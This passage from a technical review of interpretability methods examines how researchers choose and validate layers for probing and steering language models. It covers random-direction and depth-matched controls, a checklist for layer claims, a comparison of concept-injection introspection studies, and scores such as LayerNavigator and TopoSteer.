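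Comparing against random directions matters even more when an experiment removes many directions at once. In the first layer of the four-layer transformer, removing 100 of the 128 dimensions along directions found by probes reduced above-chance accuracy by 93%, but removing 100 random directions also reduced it by 59%. Removing 32 probe directions reduced it by 83%, compared with 4% for 32 random directions, which is far stronger evidence that the model needs the information the probes detect.

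Comparing against random directions can also show that part of a profile is uninformative. Jiang fine-tuned Mamba-130M to track whether a string of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones so far. At 22 of the model's 24 layers, removing the probe's direction did no more damage than removing a random one. A rise or fall in the raw effect across those layers would therefore not show where the model uses the property.

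A small effect needs a separate check, because removing one direction often leaves the information in place. When Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations, it regained the original accuracy in every case checked. On the odd-or-even task, removing a single direction reduced the small models' above-chance accuracy by at most about 5%. Removing up to 100 directions, one after another, reduced the four-layer transformer's above-chance accuracy by 95%, compared with 0.1% for random directions. A researcher who removed only one direction per layer would have wrongly concluded that the model hardly used the property.

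With N random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1). Jiang's 500 directions allow a p-value as low as 0.002, which is convincing for a single layer. But a researcher who tests 80 layers and corrects for this by dividing the 5% threshold by 80 needs at least 1,599 random directions per layer. Repeating the whole sweep with a random direction at each layer, and recording only the largest effect from each sweep, takes far fewer runs. If the real peak is higher than the peaks of 19 such random sweeps, the p-value is 0.05 and needs no further correction for selecting the best layer.

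### Control layers at the same depth

Comparing against a random direction at the same layer tests whether the direction matters, but not whether the layer is special, because the right direction might work just as well at other layers. These two questions had different answers in Henry's study.

Henry compared directions for 17 concepts across 29 models. A concept's mean difference direction changes considerably over the range of layers where the concept takes shape. The cosine similarity between the directions at the start and end of the range averaged 0.285, where 1 would mean no change. Henry proposed reading the concept just after this range, at what the paper calls the handoff layer, arguing that the direction has settled by then. Many concepts have several such ranges in one model, and so several handoff layers.

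To test the idea, Henry removed the concept's direction at the handoff layers and measured how well the final layer still separated texts with and without the concept. The separation fell by 66% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. The 66% average excludes the 21 of 493 model and concept combinations in which removing the direction did not reduce the separation.

Removing the direction at the handoff layers also worked better than removing it at the layers where separation peaked. But a handoff layer is never earlier than the corresponding peak, and the effect is measured at the end of the model. Removing the direction later leaves the model fewer layers to rebuild the distinction, so it has an advantage whether or not the direction has settled.

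In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Henry included a control for depth and treated the result as confirmation. But that control compared removal at all of a concept's handoff layers, 2.57 on average, with removal at only one other layer, matched in depth to the shallowest handoff layer. In the August 2026 revision, Henry used one control layer for each handoff layer, at the closest available depth.

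| Removal at the handoff layers compared with removal at | Handoff layers did better |
|---|---|
| The layers where separation peaked | 341 of 493 (69.2%) |
| One layer, matched to the shallowest handoff layer | 361 of 382 (94.5%) |
| One layer at similar depth for each handoff layer | 263 of 493 (53.3%) |

The last result is indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.456), and Henry withdrew the claim that the settled direction gives the handoff layer an advantage. The layer had looked special mostly because the intervention came later and at more places.

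The corrected control is imperfect because the last range in each model runs to the final layer, leaving no later layer for comparison. As a result, at least one control layer lay inside the range in 453 of the 493 cases, and a small advantage for settled directions is still possible. When Henry excluded four models with known measurement problems, the handoff layers did better in 61.2% of comparisons (p = 0.037). But this was the only one of eight combinations of model selection and test statistic to reach p < 0.05. Henry does not count it as a finding, which seems right. With eight independent tests and no real effect, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 would be 34%. These eight tests overlap, so the chance is probably lower, but picking the best of them creates the same problem as picking the best of many layers.

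Comparing a layer with randomly chosen layers is a weaker test. Henry did this in 13 models, and the handoff layers outperformed the random ones in 76.5% of cases overall, but in no more than half of cases for GPT-2 and two Qwen models. Henry did not match the random layers for depth, so part of that advantage could again come from intervening later.

### A checklist for claims about layer N

A reader who meets the claim that an effect "lives at layer N" can ask the following.

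1. What did the researchers measure? Probe accuracy alone does not show that the model uses the property at layer N.
2. How many settings did they try? Multiplying the standard error by the excess in the first table gives a rough upper limit on how much of the best score could be luck.
3. Did the same data select the layer and supply its score? If so, the score is probably too high, and the figure to look for is the score on new data.
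4. How far is layer N ahead of its neighbours? If the data cannot separate layers 12 to 17, the claim should be about layers 12 to 17.
5. Is the score at its ceiling? If several layers score 100%, the researchers need to say how they chose among them.
6. Does layer N win again with another half of the data, another training seed or reworded prompts?
7. Does the peak stay in place at half and at twice the intervention strength?
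8. What does a random direction do at layer N? The best comparison is with random directions that have a similar side effect or carry similar variation.
9. What does the same intervention do at other layers of similar depth? Both sides of the comparison should change the same number of layers.
10. Does the claim depend on finding no effect elsewhere? If a new probe can still read the property after the intervention, the lack of an effect does not show that the model ignores the property at that layer.

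## A worked case: at which layer models notice an injected concept

Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether language models can notice when someone adds a concept to their residual stream. The layers that worked best range from the first to about 70% of the way through the model. The groups tested different sets of layers, steered at different strengths and scored answers differently, and any of these differences could explain why their results disagree.

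### Concept injection in Claude

Lindsey (2026), at Anthropic, introduced the concept injection test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To make a vector for a concept such as bread, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the residual stream at one layer just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half the trials. The model had to say whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey multiplied the vector by a strength factor and added it at the layer it came from, starting just before the question and continuing through the reply.

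A second model judged the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, claim to detect a thought, name the right concept, and make the claim before mentioning the concept. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

Opus 4.1 succeeded most often when the concept was injected about two thirds of the way through its layers. Other Claude models usually peaked in the second half too, though not always as sharply. When Lindsey injected a concept after the peak layer, the model sometimes mentioned it without reporting an injected thought, or reported one only after saying the word. These replies count as failures because the model must report the injected thought before naming the concept, so part of the decline after the peak depends on the scoring.

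The peak's position is approximate because Lindsey tested roughly evenly spaced layers and used 50 concepts. If each concept had one trial per layer, a success rate of 20% would have a standard error of almost 6 percentage points. Opus 4.1 also did best at the same layer on a second task, which gives more confidence in the location. In that task, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it to name the word it was thinking about and, separately, to repeat the sentence.

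A third task had a different best layer. Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident, but it more often claimed the word was intentional if Lindsey had injected the matching concept before that reply. This effect peaked slightly past the model's halfway point and did not appear when the concept was injected at the layer two thirds of the way through. "The introspection layer" of Opus 4.1 is therefore well defined only for a specific task.

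### Where the vector comes from and where it goes in

As Lindsey acknowledges, moving to another layer in this sweep changes both where the researcher computes the vector and where they add it. The peak could therefore be the layer that represents concepts most clearly, the layer where adding a vector has the largest effect, or neither.

In the following invented example, vector quality improves steadily with the depth of the layer where the researcher computes the vector, while adding the vector at a later layer is less effective. Success is the product of vector quality and the effectiveness of adding the vector.

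| Relative depth | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of a vector computed here | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Effect of adding a good vector here | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Success when both layers are the same | 0.20 | 0.32 | **0.36** | 0.32 | 0.20 |

The sweep peaks at half depth, although concepts are clearest at the top and injection works best at the bottom.

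A two-way grid can separate the two effects. The researcher computes a vector at each layer i, adds every vector at each layer j, and records the success rate S(i, j). An ordinary sweep covers only the diagonal, where i = j. S will vary mainly with i if only the vector's source layer matters, and mainly with j if only the injection layer matters. In the invented example, the highest success rate would come from injecting a vector from depth 0.9 at depth 0.1.

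Real models are unlikely to behave so neatly, because a vector computed at one layer may mean something else at another. Henry's concept directions, for example, changed considerably over the layers where a concept takes shape. If S is low away from the diagonal, the researcher should first check whether the transplanted vector still makes the model talk about bread. If it doesn't, the low score is weak evidence about whether the model could have noticed the concept at that layer. One remedy is to fit a linear map from layer i activations to layer j activations on ordinary text, and apply it to the vector before injecting it. The vectors also need rescaling to a suitable strength at each injection layer.

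A grid over 10 layers has 100 cells at each strength. Holding each of the two layers in turn at the peak of the ordinary sweep, while varying the other, takes only 19 cells. McKenzie and colleagues in effect tested one off-diagonal cell when they added directions from layer 50 at layer 33.

### The same test in open models

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They injected at 15 positions in Qwen, from L20 to L90 in steps of 5, and at 8 in Llama, from L20 to L90 in steps of 10. Detection was highest at L30 in both models, at 53.9% in Qwen and 31.7% in Llama. (Elsewhere the paper gives a range of 19.0 to 36.6% for Qwen between L20 and L80, so the height of that peak is uncertain.)

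The paper does not make clear whether L30 means layer 30 or 30% of the depth. It calls these positions "injection layers", which suggests layer numbers. But it uses the same range for Qwen (94 layers) and Llama (126 layers), which would make more sense if the numbers were percentages.

| Label | Depth in Qwen if L is a layer number | Depth in Llama if L is a layer number | Depth in both if L is a percentage |
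|---|---|---|---|
| L20 | 21% | 16% | 20% |
| L30 | 32% | 24% | 30% |
| L70 | 74% | 56% | 70% |
| L90 | 96% | 71% | 90% |

Detection peaks in the first third of both models under either reading of L. The reading matters more for the late layers, because if L is a layer number, the Llama sweep did not cover the last 29% of the model.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They state that the model has 62 layers, so L is clearly a layer number here. They chose layer 37, at 60% of the depth, because it gave the highest rate of detecting and correctly naming an injected concept.

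In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a vector across layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B all at once, rather than sweeping the injection layer. They injected it while the model processed the first turn of a conversation, then removed it before asking about it. They did sweep the layers at which they read out the answer, using the logit lens. A difference between injection and control trials appeared around layer 48 of 64, peaked at layers 58 to 62, and shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. This peak shows where an answer becomes visible, so it is not directly comparable to L30, which concerns where an injection works.

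Two other studies focused on controls. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tested eight layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The post *Introspection or entropy?* (Sridharan, 2026) tested 14 open models at seven evenly spaced depths, given as percentages.

| Model | Where the vector goes in | Strengths | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Roughly evenly spaced layers | 2 and 4 worked best | Detection with correct naming: about two thirds of depth |
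| Qwen3-235B | 15 positions, L20 to L90 | 3.5 to 6 | Detection: L30. Correct naming: L70 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8 positions, L20 to L90 | 7 to 10 in the main results | Detection and correct naming: L30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Swept, then fixed at layer 37 of 62 | 4 | Detection with correct naming: layer 37 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Layers 21 to 42 of 64, together | 20 | No sweep of injection layers |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Layers 0, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 and 30 of 32 | 1 to 5 | Apparent detection: layer 0, but control questions shift equally |
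| 14 open models | 14, 28, 43, 57, 71, 86 and 100% of depth | 3.5 to 6 | No advantage over control questions on average |

The strengths in the table are multipliers on vectors of different lengths. Hahami et al. rescaled their vectors to length 1, while the vectors in Gemma had an average length of 4,664 before being multiplied by 4. A strength of 5 in one row may therefore not be a stronger intervention than a strength of 4 in another. Hahami et al. and Macar et al. also computed each vector at the layer where they injected it, so the two-way grid would be useful for their models too.

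### Detection and naming have different profiles

Much of the difference between the peak at L30 in Qwen and the peak two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1 comes from how the responses were scored. Lindsey required the model to name the concept. In Qwen, correct naming peaked at 13.9% at L70, which is 70 or 74% of the depth and close to the peak in Opus.

The same point may explain why Macar and colleagues used layer 75 in their tests on Qwen3-235B. If they chose it by detection and naming together, as they chose layer 37 in Gemma, the choice fits the earlier results well. Two groups could then choose layers at opposite ends of the same model without disagreeing about the data. Llama does not follow this pattern, because detection and correct naming both peaked at layer 30, where correct naming reached 12.9%.

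Gemma shows a similar split. Detection was highest for injections in the middle layers. To measure naming separately, Macar and colleagues began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought and let it fill in the concept. With this opening, the model named the injected concept more often when the injection was in later layers. A vector for bread added near the output can make the word "bread" more likely almost directly, whether or not the model has detected anything unusual.

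Lederman and Mahowald tested this explanation in Qwen by stopping the injection at the end of the question. Detection rates changed little. Mentions of the correct concept fell significantly for injections at L50 to L90, but not at L20 to L40. The late naming peak is therefore partly due to the vector still affecting each word of the reply. Lindsey also left the vector in place during the reply, so the same could be true of Opus, although the rule about order excludes replies that merely name the concept.

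When models failed to name the injected concept, their wrong guesses had little to do with it. In Qwen, 74.8% of the specific wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. If so, measuring how often the model names the concept correctly at each layer is a poor way to find the layer where it detects an injection.

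Detection rates also depend on whether incoherent replies are counted. Lederman and Mahowald calculated rates only from coherent replies, while Lindsey counted an incoherent reply as a failure. Suppose 10% of the replies at some layer are coherent and 30% of those include a claim of detection. The rate is 30% by the first method and 3% by the second. Coherence in Qwen dipped sharply between L65 and L75, where correct naming peaked, so counting every trial could lower that peak or move it.

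### Testing for a bias towards "yes" at each layer

Injecting a vector might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to anything. If this bias is stronger at some layers than others, it has a depth profile of its own, which a sweep could mistake for detection. The control is to inject the same vectors at the same layers while asking something else, and to subtract:

advantage(l) = [Y_self(l) − Y_self(none)] − [Y_control(l) − Y_control(none)]

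Y is either the rate of "yes" answers or the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", and "none" means trials without an injection. The control has to be subtracted at each layer, because a control run only at the best layer cannot show whether the same explanation applies to the other layers.

In Llama 3.1 8B, this control removed the whole effect. When a concept was injected at layer 0 with strength 5, the model seemed to detect it with 97.3% accuracy, after correction for its usual preference for "no". The difference between the "yes" and "no" logits rose by 3.19 for the detection question, but it also rose by 3.22 for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

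Sridharan found that in many models, detection questions and unrelated factual questions shifted together and at the same depths. The advantage of detection questions over factual ones averaged 0.013 logits across the 14 models, with a 95% interval from −0.138 to 0.163, but it varied from +4.14 in a small Qwen model to −2.83 in a larger one. Sridharan proposes that injection makes the model less certain of its answer, so that a confident "no" moves towards "yes". Consistent with this, confident "yes" answers tended to move towards "no", though not in every model.

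Lindsey had run a control of this kind and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions. Sridharan objects that counting answers can hide a shift in the logits. Suppose injection raises the logit difference between "yes" and "no" by 4. If those are the only two answers, a question that starts with a difference of −8 goes from a 0.03% to a 1.8% chance of "yes", while one that starts at −1 goes from 27% to 95%. Control questions should therefore start from about the same logit difference as the detection question.

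The objection explains the large models less well. Lederman and Mahowald asked both of their large models 20 ordinary questions and also looked at the logits. For questions that the models normally answered "no", injection at most layers lowered the odds of "yes" or left them unchanged. On the detection question, injection in the middle layers raised those odds, even in trials where the model denied noticing anything.

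They then tried controls that resembled the detection prompt more closely, which changed Qwen's profile considerably. In one, the model read a transcript about another model and had to say whether someone had injected a thought into that other model. At many layers, Qwen said yes about as often as it did about itself, so detection at those layers is weak evidence that it noticed its own state.

The first-person effect survived best at L20 to L35 with strengths of 5 and 6, but the bias was not negligible even there. At L30 and strength 6, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials, and in 16.3% it said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were below the rate for the real detection question.

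A later check by the same authors weakened this result. The transcript had made the control prompt much longer than the original, so they wrote equally long prompts about the model itself. These also produced few detections at early layers, so prompt length could explain the gap between prompts about the model itself and prompts about another model. With a short prompt about another model, claims of detection rose a lot but often stayed significantly below the first-person rate. The first-person prompt probably keeps some advantage at early layers, but the size of that advantage depends heavily on the wording.

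### How far the replies go

The most common reply to the charge of bias is that models almost never report an injected thought without an injection. This rules out the prompt alone as the cause of the claims, but it doesn't rule out that injection causes a general shift towards "yes". The evidence also comes from fairly few trials. Lederman and Mahowald found no false alarms in 30 trials with Qwen and 50 with Llama, which is compatible with true rates of up to about 10% and 6%. Macar and colleagues found none in Gemma when they numbered the trials from 1 to 10, but the words "Trial 30" reliably led the model to falsely report an injected thought about apples.

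Macar and colleagues have stronger evidence that injection doesn't simply push the model towards answering "yes". They took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between their vectors, once in each direction. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions triggered detection. If detection depended on a single direction, reversing a vector that triggers it should push the model towards "no".

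They also traced the effect to features in the MLPs. They took up to 200 features that normally promote "no" and reset them to their values without injection, which cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Resetting the 200 that most promote "yes" made no measurable difference. So injection seems to work by switching off a default "no". This doesn't fit well with a simple push towards "yes", but is closer to Sridharan's idea that injection weakens a confident "no". Running the same test on factual questions would help to distinguish these explanations.

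Other tests avoid "yes" and "no" answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the vector, then asked their model to pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine. With the most favourable prompt, it correctly picked programming in 99.9% of cases and death in 89%, but never cats or bread. In a comment on Sridharan's post, a member of the group pointed out that neither a general bias nor a vector still active during the reply could produce this result. Lederman and Mahowald answer that it shows only that traces of the injection persist, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this.

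Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked Llama 3.1 8B which sentence it was. The model did better than chance only when the injection was in an early layer. Accuracy peaked at 88% at layer 2 of 32 and was at or below the 10% expected by chance from layer 11 onwards.

The vectors in that test had the same length at every layer, and the residual stream is usually shortest at the start, so they disturbed early layers most. This probably exaggerates the early peak. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because strengths went up to 20, and in the *CLaS-Bench* results for the same model, a vector of length 5 added at around layer 20 or later was enough to change the language of the answers.

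### Which disagreements more layers could settle

Testing more layers would help locate a peak that lies between widely spaced samples. In Llama 3.1 405B, detection was 31.7% at L30 and 28.7% at L40, so the true peak could be anywhere between L20 and L40. For Opus 4.1, testing every layer around the peak would show whether one layer stands out or several neighbours work about equally well.

*Latent Introspection* also leaves open whether all 22 layers matter or only a few, because it injects into all of them together. A sweep with a narrower band, perhaps four layers wide, would locate the effect better. It would need its own search over strengths, because the additions accumulate in the residual stream and a strength chosen for 22 layers may not suit four.

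Sparse sampling is a less likely explanation for Sridharan's finding of almost no advantage on average, because the seven depths include 28, 57 and 71%, each within about 4 percentage points of a peak reported in one of the larger models. Averaging is a greater concern. If the score pools all seven depths and a model has an advantage at only one, the average will be a seventh of the advantage at that depth. Publishing the advantage at each depth, with an uncertainty interval, would settle this without testing more layers.

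Post-training and prompts account for other differences. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported detecting a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. In the chat version, removing the direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at the same layer and strength, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A low detection rate at some layer may therefore reflect a tendency not to report thoughts.

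Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that the prompt affected detection. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, adding a document arguing that models can detect injections raised the probability of "yes" after an injection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A prompt can also change the shape of a layer profile, as the longer prompts did in Qwen3-235B, so sweeps with different prompts may peak at different layers in the same model.

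Two studies disagree about whether Llama 3.1 405B shows the effect. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a 2026 post, reports a null result under a strict scoring rule and suggests that Anthropic's post-training explains why Claude shows the effect. Lederman and Mahowald found that the same Llama model could detect injected concepts, but only at high injection strengths, and it named the concept correctly at most 12.9% of the time, even with a lenient judge. Testing whether injection strength explains the disagreement would require new runs. Testing whether scoring explains it would be easier, because each group could apply the other's rule to its saved replies.

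## Choosing layers without a full sweep

Testing every layer of a large model at several steering strengths can take hundreds of runs per behaviour, so researchers often look for a shortcut. Some copy a relative depth that worked in another model. Others rank the layers before steering, using a score computed from saved activations. Researchers can also choose a different layer for each input or use many layers together.

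### Borrowing a relative depth

The best evidence for borrowing comes from a single model family. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, such as whether a named person served in the US Army or the Marine Corps. Using 100,000 labels, they fitted a probe to the residual stream at the last prompt token in every layer of seven Qwen2.5 models.

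| Model size | Best layer | Relative depth | AUROC gain over the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 16 of 24 | 67% | 0.084 |
| 1.5B | 18 of 28 | 64% | 0.085 |
| 3B | 27 of 36 | 75% | 0.056 |
| 7B | 19 of 28 | 68% | 0.049 |
| 14B | 31 of 48 | 65% | 0.022 |
| 32B | 45 of 64 | 70% | 0.025 |
| 72B | 64 of 80 | 80% | 0.018 |

We can test the shortcut on these figures by predicting each model's best layer from the average relative depth of the best layers in the other six. The prediction is within three layers for every model up to 32B, but for the 72B model it gives layer 54, which is 10 layers too early. This error may lower the score only slightly, since even that model's last layer scores just 0.018 below its best, but scores could fall faster in the layers before the best one.

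In their main experiments, Wu and Wei tested most models at 40, 60, 70, 80 and 100% of the depth and used the results to choose among them, rather than relying on one borrowed depth. This avoids most of the computation of a full sweep and protects against a bad guess.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found a much wider spread. They asked seven models 500 trivia questions and trained probes to predict, before the first word of the answer, whether the model would answer incorrectly. The best layer was at 9% of the depth in GPT-2 Small, 59% in GPT-2 XL and 85% in Qwen2.5-7B. Three Pythia models peaked at 45%, 47% and 25%. A fourth peaked at 0%, the embedding layer, and Roy and colleagues suspect that this result may come from a fault in their pipeline.

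Much of this spread could be noise. At that token position, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.66 across the seven models. With 500 questions, the standard error is roughly 0.025 to 0.045, so a difference of a few hundredths is too small to rank layers reliably. Pythia-160M's probe scored below chance, so the location of its "best" layer isn't informative.

Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B, and the best layer was 19 of 28 for judging statements and about 24 of 28 for predicting wrong answers. Both groups read activations at the end of the prompt, but Wu and Wei's prompt already contained the claim to be judged, while Roy and colleagues' prompt contained only a question, so their probe had to anticipate an answer the model had not yet written. Wu and Wei also used the base model, and Roy and colleagues used the instruction-tuned one. Any of these differences, or noise in the smaller study, could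 explain the gap of about five layers.

Borrowing a layer is riskier for interventions. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families on 11 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms or translating words. One of its methods, the task vector, takes the residual stream from a prompt with five worked examples and inserts it at the same layer of a prompt with none. If the vector carries the task, the model should perform about as well as it does with the examples.

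Da Silva and colleagues searched every layer and kept the best. Even at that layer, the task vector recovered less than half of the model's performance with five examples in 31% of combinations of model and task. The best layer varied widely across models and tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer. They found no clear pattern that explained these differences by the number of layers, the number of attention heads, vocabulary size or other design choices. A researcher therefore can't tell from a new model's specifications whether a layer that worked in another model will work in this one.

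The evidence supports using the depth found in one model to choose layers in another size of the same model family, if the task, token position and measurement stay the same. In a different family, that depth is only a starting point for the search.

### Agreement between difference vectors

Researchers can score layers using the model's own activations, without relying on another model. If they are building a mean difference vector, they already have pairs of activations with and without the property, so they can score each layer with almost no extra work.

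Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, score a layer by how well the individual differences agree in direction. ("Rank-1" steering means adding one fixed vector.) They subtract the two activations in each pair, rescale each difference to length 1, and average the cosine similarity over all pairs of differences:

A(l) = average of cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all i < j

The following example has two layers with three difference vectors each, in two dimensions.

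| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference vectors | (5, 0), (4, 3), (4, −3) | (5, 0), (3, 4), (3, −4) |
| Cosine similarities | 0.80, 0.80, 0.28 | 0.60, 0.60, −0.28 |
| Agreement score A | **0.63** | 0.31 |
| Length of the mean difference | 4.33 | 3.67 |

For the first two vectors at layer A, the cosine similarity is (5 × 4 + 0 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.80. Layer A scores higher because its vectors point in more similar directions, so less of their length cancels when the researcher averages them. For N vectors of length 1, the squared length of their average is 1/N + (1 − 1/N)A, where A is the score, not the layer. With hundreds of vectors, the squared length is close to A, so a score of 0.25 means that the average is about half as long as the original vectors.

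Robertson and colleagues used the score to narrow an automated search over layers and strengths. For each of 20 concepts, they compared searching all layers with searching only the 15 highest-scoring ones. Across three models, the restriction cut the number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best result from 13.7 to 8.2 on average. The quality of the final setting changed by only 0.16 points on a 100-point scale.

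Restricting the search saves five or six trials per concept, which is useful but modest. In Gemma-2-2B, 15 layers is more than half of the model, so the score only had to rule out the weaker half. The restriction noticeably hurt steering in 8 of 60 model-concept combinations, by 10.8 points in the worst case.

These failures probably occur because the score uses activations from the end of the prompt, while the steering vector comes from activations averaged over the reply. In most of the failures, the profile of agreement across layers at the end of the prompt was largely unrelated to the profile over the reply. Researchers can check for this in advance, and Robertson and colleagues recommend a wider search in such cases.

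The same vectors can also help identify concepts that will be hard to steer at any layer. Robertson and colleagues divide the agreement among differences from the same question by the agreement among all differences. A high ratio means that the direction is consistent within each question but varies between questions, so a single vector is a compromise. Concepts with higher ratios tended to have lower best scores (correlation −0.46).

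### LayerNavigator and TopoSteer

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, combine a similar measure of agreement with a measure of how well the layer separates the two classes:

S(l) = D(l) + C(l), with D = B / (B + W)

C is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the individual differences, which is 0.87 for layer A above and 0.73 for layer B. The quantity B is the variation between the class averages along the steering direction, and W is the variation within the classes, so D is close to 1 when the classes hardly overlap. Sun and colleagues report that choosing layers this way gives better steering than existing methods, with no extra data and negligible extra computing.

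Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, measure how spread out the differences are. They rescale every coordinate so that layers are comparable, treat each difference as a point, and connect all the points with the shortest possible set of links. The score is the total length of those links:

s(l) = sum of link lengths in the minimum spanning tree

If the toy vectors are already on a common scale, the first point at layer A is 3.16 from each of the others, so the tree has length 6.32. At layer B, both links are 4.47 long, so the tree has length 8.94. TopoSteer therefore ranks layer B higher, while the agreement score and C rank layer A higher. A second version of TopoSteer also ranks layer B higher. It first scales every difference to length 1, so it depends only on how much the directions disagree.

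Scores with opposite preferences both seem to help, yet they come from different data. Robertson and colleagues compare activations before the model replies. Nguyen and colleagues compare them after adding "Yes" or "No" to a question, and the answer that fits the target behaviour is "Yes" for half the questions and "No" for the rest. Each difference therefore includes the gap between the two words, which points in opposite directions in the two halves. This lowers agreement between the differences but doesn't affect their mean, because the two halves cancel. It doesn't fully explain TopoSteer's preferences, because removing the Yes/No gap left the five highest-scoring layers unchanged in the one task Nguyen and colleagues show in detail.

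They also prove that TopoSteer and D can rank layers in opposite orders. If the class averages stay fixed and the variation around them grows by a factor σ, the tree becomes σ times as long, while D falls to B / (B + σ²W). With B = W, doubling the variation doubles the TopoSteer score and lowers D from 0.5 to 0.2. The evidence that a longer tree means better steering comes from experiments, not from this proof.

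In those experiments, Nguyen and colleagues steered five models towards six personality traits and measured the probability of the answer that fits the trait. The following figures are averages of their results over the models for steering at one layer.

| How the layer was chosen | Probability of the target answer |
|---|---|
| No steering | 75.3% |
| At random | 76.6% |
| Highest separability D | 76.5% |
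| LayerNavigator | 77.7% |
| TopoSteer | 78.0% |
| TopoSteer with differences of length 1 | 79.2% |

Choosing layers by separability alone did no better than choosing them at random, and the other scores beat random choice by only 1 to 3 points. The last version's 1.6-point advantage over LayerNavigator comes almost entirely from Qwen2.5-3B, and it shrinks to 0.1 points without that model.

Nguyen and colleagues report 15 comparisons between TopoSteer and LayerNavigator when steering one to three layers together. The version of TopoSteer that scales differences to length 1 won 10, tied one and lost four. The version without that step won seven, tied one and lost seven. A researcher who doesn't know in advance which version suits a model can't count on the better result.

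### Why separability can pick the wrong layer

A simpler rule uses the steering vector as a classifier and excludes layers where it performs badly. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) steers at a layer only if the vector's F1 score there exceeds 0.7, where

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP counts the positive examples that the classifier labels correctly, FP the negative examples it labels positive, and FN the positive examples it misses. On data with equal numbers of both classes, a classifier that labels every example positive scores 0.67, so a threshold of 0.7 is low. The rule also scores the vector on the same examples used to build it, which inflates the score.

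Even this lenient rule can exclude the best layer for steering. In Sadeghi and Becker's sweep, truthfulness steering in Gemma worked best at layer 21, where the mean difference had an AUROC of only 0.596. If the classifier's scores for each class are normally distributed with equal spread, a cutoff halfway between the class averages gives an F1 of about 0.57.

This can happen because separability depends on the variation within each class, which doesn't affect the steering vector. Suppose the steering vector, the difference between the class averages, has length 2 at two layers. Within each class, the standard deviation is 2 at the earlier layer and 0.5 at the later one. A probe along the mean difference would have an AUROC of about 0.76 at the earlier layer and almost 1 at the later one. Whether adding the vector changes the model's behaviour depends on what the remaining layers do with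 it, and D contains no information about those layers.

Nguyen and colleagues steered three of the 36 layers in Qwen2.5-3B towards conscientiousness. D and LayerNavigator both selected layers 21 to 23, and steering these layers gave the target answer a probability of 51.58%. TopoSteer with differences of length 1 selected layers 33 to 35, which raised the probability to 84.86%. Layers 33 to 35 are at or near the top of the model, and the test measures only a one-word answer, so they may not be the best layers for longer replies.

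Roy and colleagues tried the most direct version of the shortcut, steering at each model's best probing layer along the difference between the class averages there. This did not correct a single wrong answer in any of seven models at six strengths. The result is weaker evidence than it looks because their probes barely worked, they steered at only one token, and if a model never learned an answer, steering may have nothing to recover.

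Some evidence favours separability. Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues report in *Predictable Steering* that it reliably identifies the best steering layer. Their measure, d′, is the distance between the class averages along the steering direction, divided by the within-class standard deviation. With classes of equal size, D = d′² / (d′² + 4), so D and d′ rank layers in the same order when computed from the same activations. Separability may work for some models and behaviours and fail for others, so for a new behaviour the top-ranked layer is worth checking against a few random ones.

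### A different layer for each input

A single best layer may suit some inputs much better than others. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, measured this for 13 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question, they steered the model at seven strengths, including zero, and fitted a straight line to the log-probability of the target answer minus that of its opposite. The slope is the question's steerability.

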